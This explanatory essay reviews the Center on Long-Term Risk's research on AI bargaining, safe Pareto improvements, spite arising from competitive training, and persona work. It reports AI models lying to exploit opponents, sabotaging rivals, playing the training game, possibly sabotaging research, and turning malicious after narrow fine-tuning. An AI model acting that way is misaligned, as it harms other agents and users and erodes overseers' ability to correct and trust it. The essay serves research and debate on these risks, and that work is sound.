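Timing could also cause lock-out. Surrogate goals arguably work only if an AI adopts them before it makes other bargaining commitments. In the example above, a successor that hates the tokens being burned has something to lose from provoking B, so it will bargain carefully. If A fixes its demands first, knowing that B's threats will soon target the tokens, it has little reason for restraint, and B has little reason to accept the arrangement. If this is right, nobody can simply leave the matter to later, wiser AIs, because an AI may already have made other commitments by then.

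CLR hopes to turn such scenarios into a checklist for AIs and the people who oversee them, a more modest version of the manual that Clifton and colleagues proposed in 2022. It also plans to test whether current models endorse commitments incompatible with SPIs, fail to suggest an SPI where one is clearly advisable, or make obvious errors when they reason about one. The tests would begin with conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents in more realistic settings.

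DiGiovanni admits that clear failures may turn up in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and that evidence from current models may not carry over to future ones. Correcting these failures could also have large harmful side effects. For example, a model that has learned to be wary of commitments might delay a commitment that would have made an SPI possible. CLR therefore wants to concentrate on unmistakable errors and leave models' general bargaining style alone.

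Progress has been slow, mostly because few people do this work. CLR's *Summer Update 2026* mentions a brief report on whether models will make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), and says CLR has very limited capacity for this work. According to CLR's *Announcing the Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals*, the notice for an introductory course, the whole field has the equivalent of about two and a half full-time workers.

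### Whether AIs would work it out anyway

In the agenda, DiGiovanni acknowledges that AIs advanced enough to cause a catastrophe will probably use SPIs by default. The case for the research is that the stakes are too high to rely on this probability, and that ordinary progress in AI may not produce careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining.

When DiGiovanni posted the agenda on LessWrong, a commenter asked why powerful AIs wouldn't figure all this out themselves, and what tests of current models could reveal about them. DiGiovanni replied that AI safety researchers often study current systems to prepare for more dangerous ones, and linked a sequence of posts on why work on AI conflict is urgent and cannot all be left to AIs. DiGiovanni also conceded that the agenda's short argument wasn't meant to be very compelling on its own, because it was written for readers who already share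 CLR's priorities. Another researcher, who had earlier published objections to surrogate goals, asked for a list of scenarios in which SPIs should help. The request seems fair, since the research programme's founding posts also gave few concrete examples.

The commenter's doubt is most justified for the mathematical part of the work. SPI research consists partly of stating and proving theorems about games, and AIs powerful enough to cause a catastrophe would presumably not struggle with that.

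Other parts of the research are harder to check. In April, DiGiovanni reported an informal impression that current models were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with plenty of context, though they helped with some tasks. This may already be out of date, since DiGiovanni thought the range of tasks that models could help with might soon grow quickly. The difficulty of checking will probably last longer, because a computer can verify a proof but not whether the theorem's assumptions describe how real AIs will bargain. DiGiovanni expects one of the main bottlenecks to be knowing which conceptual tasks people can trust AIs to do, and CLR is building a benchmark to find out.

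Misaligned assistants might also deliberately sabotage the research. DiGiovanni is not very worried about this, because SPIs should benefit misaligned AIs too. That is reasonable for AIs that act on their bargaining interests, but an AI could do poor work for other reasons.

All this makes a reasonable case for leaving much of the theory to AIs. The case for acting before they finish it is that their help may come too late: even an assistant that understands SPIs perfectly is of little use to developers who have already fixed their AI's demands, or who never thought to ask it about SPIs.

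## Whether conflict can be reduced if alignment fails, and whether the effect can be known

Clifton and colleagues still want to prevent conflict when alignment fails, because a misaligned AI in conflict might cause an outcome worse than extinction. Threats to cause suffering make the most sense when at least one of the AIs is aligned enough to care about what people care about.

It's also harder to leave this problem to AI assistants, because AIs may become incorrigibly misaligned (resistant to human correction) before they can do much useful research on conflict.

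People who can't give an AI the goals they want will probably struggle to control how it bargains. Clifton and colleagues therefore favour coarse changes, such as making an AI less inclined to seek conflict, over fine ones, such as teaching it to reason cautiously about commitments. Preferences may also last longer than bargaining habits, because agents generally try to preserve what they value.

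### How competition could select for spite

Their main example extends a thought experiment about the SmartVault, an AI that guards a vault and has a "reporter" to answer people's questions about it. Suppose developers train two SmartVault reporters in a shared environment and repeatedly keep whichever gets the higher reward. A reporter can then get the higher reward by doing well itself or by making the other do badly.

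Call their rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$. Suppose the first reporter can either gain 3 points for itself, or lose 1 point while costing its rival 5. The honest gain puts it 3 points ahead, but the sabotage puts it 4 points ahead, so the developers' method favours sabotage. More generally, such training selects for agents that act as if they were maximising

$$r_1-\alpha r_2,$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on harming the other agent. In this example, any $\alpha$ above 0.8 is enough to make sabotage the better choice.

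The reporter may learn to value something that went along with reward in training, such as people's approval, rather than reward itself. Clifton and colleagues argue that it may then learn to maximise $f_1-\alpha f_2$, where $f_1$ is the stand-in for its own reward and $f_2$ is the stand-in for its rival's. This goal is spiteful whatever the stand-ins are, so developers can remove the pressure towards spite without identifying them, by judging each reporter on its own score. The reporters might still learn to lie, but they would no longer learn to sabotage each other as well.

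Similarly, someone watching humans evolve might not have guessed which substitutes for reproductive success people would come to value, but might have predicted from the competition between people that they would sometimes want to harm or help one another.

This argument only works before the AI starts "playing the training game", which means behaving well in training because it understands that doing so serves its own goals. After that, an AI with almost any goal would behave in whatever way scores best, so changing the scoring would change its behaviour but not necessarily its goal.

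Spite also has to generalise, because an AI that learned to lower one particular rival's score might be harmless elsewhere. Clifton and colleagues think broader spite is more likely if an AI trains in several environments that reward harming others, because "work out what my opponent wants and prevent it" is a simpler rule than a separate target for each environment. That seems plausible, but it's a guess about how neural networks learn, and the whole argument depends on it.

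### Where spite might come from

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) developed the idea further in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*. Their definition of spite includes a general wish to do harm, which is rare in humans, as well as vengefulness and hatred of a particular group.

The sequence describes several ways training could produce spite. Harming others may directly improve an agent's score, as in the SmartVault example. An AI may also pick up spite from people, for example by imitating someone who retaliates even when it doesn't benefit them. Or spite may emerge by accident as the AI generalises, with no clear pressure towards it in the training data.

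The remaining route to spite is its use as a commitment device. If others can see that an agent enjoys revenge, they may give in to that agent more often, so training may favour agents that really enjoy revenge. One LessWrong reader was puzzled that a preference could be both strategic and intrinsic. It can be both because the training process, not the agent, selects the preference for its strategic effects.

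Training might also fail to correct excessive harshness. Suppose two agents cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. Neither ever betrays the other, so the punishment never happens in training and never hurts their performance. An agent could finish training with a far harsher response than anyone intended.

Macé and colleagues suggest several changes to training:

- judge agents on absolute performance and give them some reward for benefiting others
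- replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills
- remove games like Chicken, where one player's aggression makes aggression less worthwhile for the other
- filter vindictive examples out of human data, and search for situations that provoke spite in order to penalise it

Developers will still want AIs that can punish bad behaviour when punishment deters it. So although these changes sound easy to make, developers would need a way to tell deterrence from spite, and evidence that the changes don't make their AIs less competitive.

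### When early training would affect the final goal

Whether any of this would work on a misaligned AI depends on how its goals form. In what alignment researchers call a high path-dependence world, the order of events in training matters. An AI first picks up various rough motivations, some of which later develop into a coherent goal, and it starts playing the training game only after that. To reduce spite in this case, developers must be able to predict which motivations a training method will produce and whether the resulting goal will be more or less spiteful.

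If training has low path-dependence, an AI's early motivations have little effect on its final ones. The final motivations depend on what the training objective rewards and on which solutions neural networks tend to learn. A less competitive objective could still help, but only if training doesn't tend to produce AIs that pretend to share it, and if the goal the AI learns carries over to new situations as intended.

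Macé and colleagues were not confident that either set of conditions holds. They continued the work because nothing known about alignment seemed to rule it out, and because developers might accept changes that took little effort.

They also considered that the work could backfire, because an AI that others see as less spiteful may get worse deals. In the earlier bargaining example, mild spite raised the smallest share B would accept from 20 to about 27, so an aligned AI in B's position could get about 7 units less without it. They expected the effect to be small, since opponents may not know how spiteful an AI is or may have fixed their demands already. The loss would also matter less if the AI were misaligned, which is when they expected the work to make the most difference. Overall, they thought reducing spite was moderately more likely to help than to harm.

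This reply is reasonable, but it weakens one of the sequence's reasons for worry. If opponents can't observe spite, removing it does little harm in bargaining, but spite also can't work as a commitment device. The other three routes don't depend on anyone observing spite.

### What experiments have found

In 2023 a reader pointed out that language model training did not include a phase of competition between agents. That has begun to change. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained language models through self-play on zero-sum games to improve their reasoning, and *GameSmith* (2026) scaled up this kind of training with synthesised games.

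Zero-sum games pose a slightly different problem from the SmartVaults. If the two rewards always add up to a constant $c$, then

$$r_1-\alpha r_2=(1+\alpha)r_1-\alpha c.$$

For any $\alpha$ above $-1$, maximising this is the same as maximising $r_1$. A selfish agent ($\alpha=0$), a spiteful one ($\alpha=1$) and even one that cares half as much about its opponent as about itself ($\alpha=-0.5$) would all play the same way. The rewards therefore neither favour nor discourage spite relative to selfishness. Which preference an AI learns has to depend on something else, which only experiments can identify.

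To find out, CLR's researchers studied whether how a model represents goals early in training affects its later behaviour, and then whether reinforcement learning on constant-sum games makes models spiteful, according to CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*. The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute funded the work, which was unpublished at the time. In early December 2026, CLR's *Research*, a list of 140 outputs, still included no such result. The experiments could have found nothing or been inconclusive, or perhaps nobody has written them up.

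The closest published evidence comes from *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025), by researchers mostly at Mila, a Canadian AI institute. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on three games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off. One was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the name removed and neutral labels for the moves, so that the models couldn't just recall the textbook answer. In another, two players divided hats, books and balls that they valued differently.

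In the third game, Trust-and-Split, each player gets a private rock, paper or scissors hand. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, and the other values each at 1. The players exchange one message each and then say how many coins they want. If all the coins go to the player who values them more, the total payoff is 100. If both players demand everything, each gets five coins, and the total is 55.

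Each model played against itself and learned only from its own payoff. In all three games and all three families, the models ended up playing greedily, including those that had started out more cooperative. In Trust-and-Split, they honestly told each other their hands and then demanded all the coins.

Piche and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model against a fixed copy of GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model. After about 150 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit its opponent, sometimes by lying about who had the winning hand. They ran this experiment only once because of the cost.

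### Greed, spite and retaliation

None of this shows that the models became spiteful, because an agent that cared only about its own payoff would also demand every coin. To detect spite, researchers would have to test whether a model would give up some of its own payoff to hurt another player, preferably in a situation unlike its training. The experiments do show that the structure of a game can override whatever cooperative habits a model learned from human text. This gives some reason to hope that researchers can predict a model's behaviour from its training environment, at least within that environment.

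*neuralFOMO* (2025) tested for envy more directly. Eight models chose between four ways of allocating points. They could then change their choice after learning that another model was ahead or behind, and again after seeing what that model had chosen. The design covers 896 conversations for each set of payoffs. But it tests existing models, so it can't show whether competitive training makes a model more envious.

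One remedy in Piche and colleagues' study was to reward agents for the sum of both payoffs, which amounts to setting $\alpha$ to $-1$. These agents cooperated perfectly with each other in Trust-and-Split, but greedy agents exploited them and took the maximum reward. This is a small-scale example of the backfire risk that Macé and colleagues had considered, and it came from a strong form of one of the changes they proposed.

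A method called Advantage Alignment did better. It reinforces an agent's action at time $t$ in proportion to

$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k,$$

where $A^1_t$ and $A^2_t$ measure how much better than usual the action turned out for the agent and its opponent, $\gamma$ discounts later effects, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the added term. If the game has gone well for the agent so far, the sum is positive and the method rewards helping the opponent. If it has gone badly, the sum is negative and the method rewards hurting the opponent.

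The resulting agents learned tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma, copying the other player's last move. In the game with hats, books and balls, they achieved about 86% of the payoff from full cooperation. Six of eight training runs reached high joint payoffs. Piche and colleagues then trained new agents against the agents from those six runs in Trust-and-Split. The new agents learned to cooperate because they couldn't do better by cheating.

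But in the game with hats, books and balls, a single defection could make an agent defect for the rest of the game. This resembles the unforgivingness that Clifton listed among conflict-prone preferences. The agent may be retaliating only as a strategy, but Macé and colleagues feared that rewarding retaliation could be one way an AI comes to want revenge for its own sake. An intervention that makes AIs harder to exploit could therefore make some conflicts worse.

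### Spite as part of a personality

CLR's own experiments have moved away from games. CLR's *Model Persona Research Agenda* describes a shift from measuring conflict-related traits to understanding and steering how traits such as spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness emerge, including outside conflict. The agenda treats a "persona" as a bundle of tendencies that go together in a model's training data, so training one may bring out the others. Traits like these also go together in people. In a 2018 study by Moshagen and colleagues of 1,261 people, spitefulness correlated at 0.74 with psychopathy and 0.59 with sadism.

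CLR staff helped discover emergent misalignment in language models. Researchers trained models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models then gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans, in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Some models gave misaligned answers up to half the time. In a later study, researchers trained GPT-4.1 to cheat at harmless tasks, such as writing poetry for a flawed grader, and it then encouraged users to poison their husbands. Even training on unpopular aesthetic preferences led GPT-4.1 to give misaligned answers 15.9% of the time.

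The effect doesn't always occur. Another group trained a model using only reinforcement learning on tasks with exploitable scoring, and the model cheated often but did not become broadly malicious.

These results make the risk of spite arising by accident look more serious, since none of the training data involved competition between agents. They also weaken the hope that developers can prevent spite just by removing competitive games from training. Few people would have predicted from the structure of the task that training a model to prefer unpopular music could make it malicious.

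Some results on steering are encouraging. In "inoculation prompting", developers add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted trait, and leave it out afterwards. In a toy experiment, researchers trained a model on answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction to always speak Spanish. Without the instruction, the model wrote in capitals but answered in English. The technique also reduced emergent misalignment. Inoculation prompting is the kind of coarse intervention that Clifton and colleagues hoped for, though later CLR work found that prompts similar to the original instruction can still bring the trait back.

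In mid-2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk decided to focus its experiments on malevolent personas. Nobody has yet shown that an early change to a model's persona would survive in a capable AI that later starts playing the training game.

### The cluelessness objection

Even if these interventions worked as intended, they might do more harm than good. In January 2025, Clifton stepped down as CLR's executive director after becoming convinced that nobody can tell whether work to reduce s-risks raises or lowers expected suffering. CLR's other conceptual researchers (DiGiovanni, Macé and Anni Leskelä) had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. Clifton moved partly into funding animal welfare work, though he was not confident that it avoids the same objection.

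The three people who wrote the 2023 post on spite had all come to doubt judgements like its claim that an intervention is "moderately more likely" to help than to harm.

DiGiovanni set out the argument in a series of posts in 2025, and *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni 2026) divides it into three premises. The first is that an impartial altruist who prefers one action to another needs some reason to expect that a better-informed, idealised version of themselves would calculate a higher expected value for the preferred action. The second is that someone who understands the consequences too coarsely has no such reason. The third is that everyone's understanding is that coarse when the consequences extend across the whole future.

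A made-up example shows how this could apply to spite. Suppose that reducing spite has a 1–3% chance of preventing a loss of 100 units, and a 1–5% chance of causing a loss of 50 by making an aligned AI exploitable. The expected effect then lies anywhere from $-1.5$ to $+2.5$. Someone who used the midpoints of the probabilities would get $+0.5$ and go ahead. DiGiovanni would call the choice of midpoints arbitrary, and say that the intervention is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as doing nothing. Adding a certain benefit of 1 unit would change the range to $-0.5$ to $+3.5$, which still wouldn't settle whether intervening is better.

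People can be confident that eating a sandwich is safe because they understand how food affects them and have eaten many sandwiches without harm. DiGiovanni argues that they have neither kind of assurance about actions meant to shape the far future. Nobody has watched a civilisation develop after superintelligence, and people who tried to improve the long-term future have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their conclusions. For example, early warnings about AGI may have encouraged people to found the companies that are now racing to build it.

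DiGiovanni argues that not knowing whether the unknown effects are good or bad overall is no reason to assume they exactly cancel out. Forecasters do surprisingly well on complicated political questions, such as how long wars will last, but these mostly involve familiar human behaviour, so that record is little evidence that they can predict the effects of AI policy on the distant future.

A harder objection is that people's judgements about the far future may be slightly better than chance, which would be enough to act on. DiGiovanni replies that there is no direct evidence for this, that the ideas people think of may be biased, and that it's unclear how to weigh an intuition against everything it might leave out. These are serious points, but someone can admit that the weighing is rough and still think a rough answer is better than none. DiGiovanni also reports feeling relatively confused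 about whether people should always form a best guess and what standard impartial altruists should use.

The objection applies to general alignment research as much as to conflict-specific work, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other. It also doesn't affect other reasons for acting, such as honesty, compassion or concern for people alive now. In a 2025 paper, Clifton, DiGiovanni and two colleagues explored whether people could set aside the consequences they are clueless about and decide based on the rest. They concluded that this would favour helping in the near term, so it wouldn't answer the objection for most work on s-risks.

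### How CLR carried on

Clifton's successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, said they took the arguments seriously. They agreed that long-term consequences are hard to predict and that efforts to reduce s-risks are especially fragile because s-risks are already unlikely. They remained convinced that CLR's mission should continue, but gave no detailed rebuttal when they took over.

CLR's practical response was a line of research called "strategic readiness", which its *2025 Plans* describes as understanding when and how interventions robustly reduce s-risks. By late 2025, CLR was using it to look for ways its work on personas and safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) could backfire, and for signs that the time was right to intervene. Much of this research is not public. It might reveal unnoticed backfire risks, but DiGiovanni's argument is partly about risks that people cannot list.

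DiGiovanni stayed and now leads CLR's work on SPIs. The nearest thing to a public explanation is CLR's description of SPIs as "one of the most robust levers" against catastrophic AI conflict. An SPI's guarantee to the agents who use it holds even if nobody guesses their original strategies correctly. That may make SPIs more promising than making an AI less spiteful, which can leave the AI worse off against some opponents.

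However, the guarantee covers only agents who use an SPI, and only once they use it, so it doesn't cover the effects of a research programme that tries to persuade companies to build SPIs into their AIs. CLR has studied cases in which efforts to promote SPIs might undermine them.
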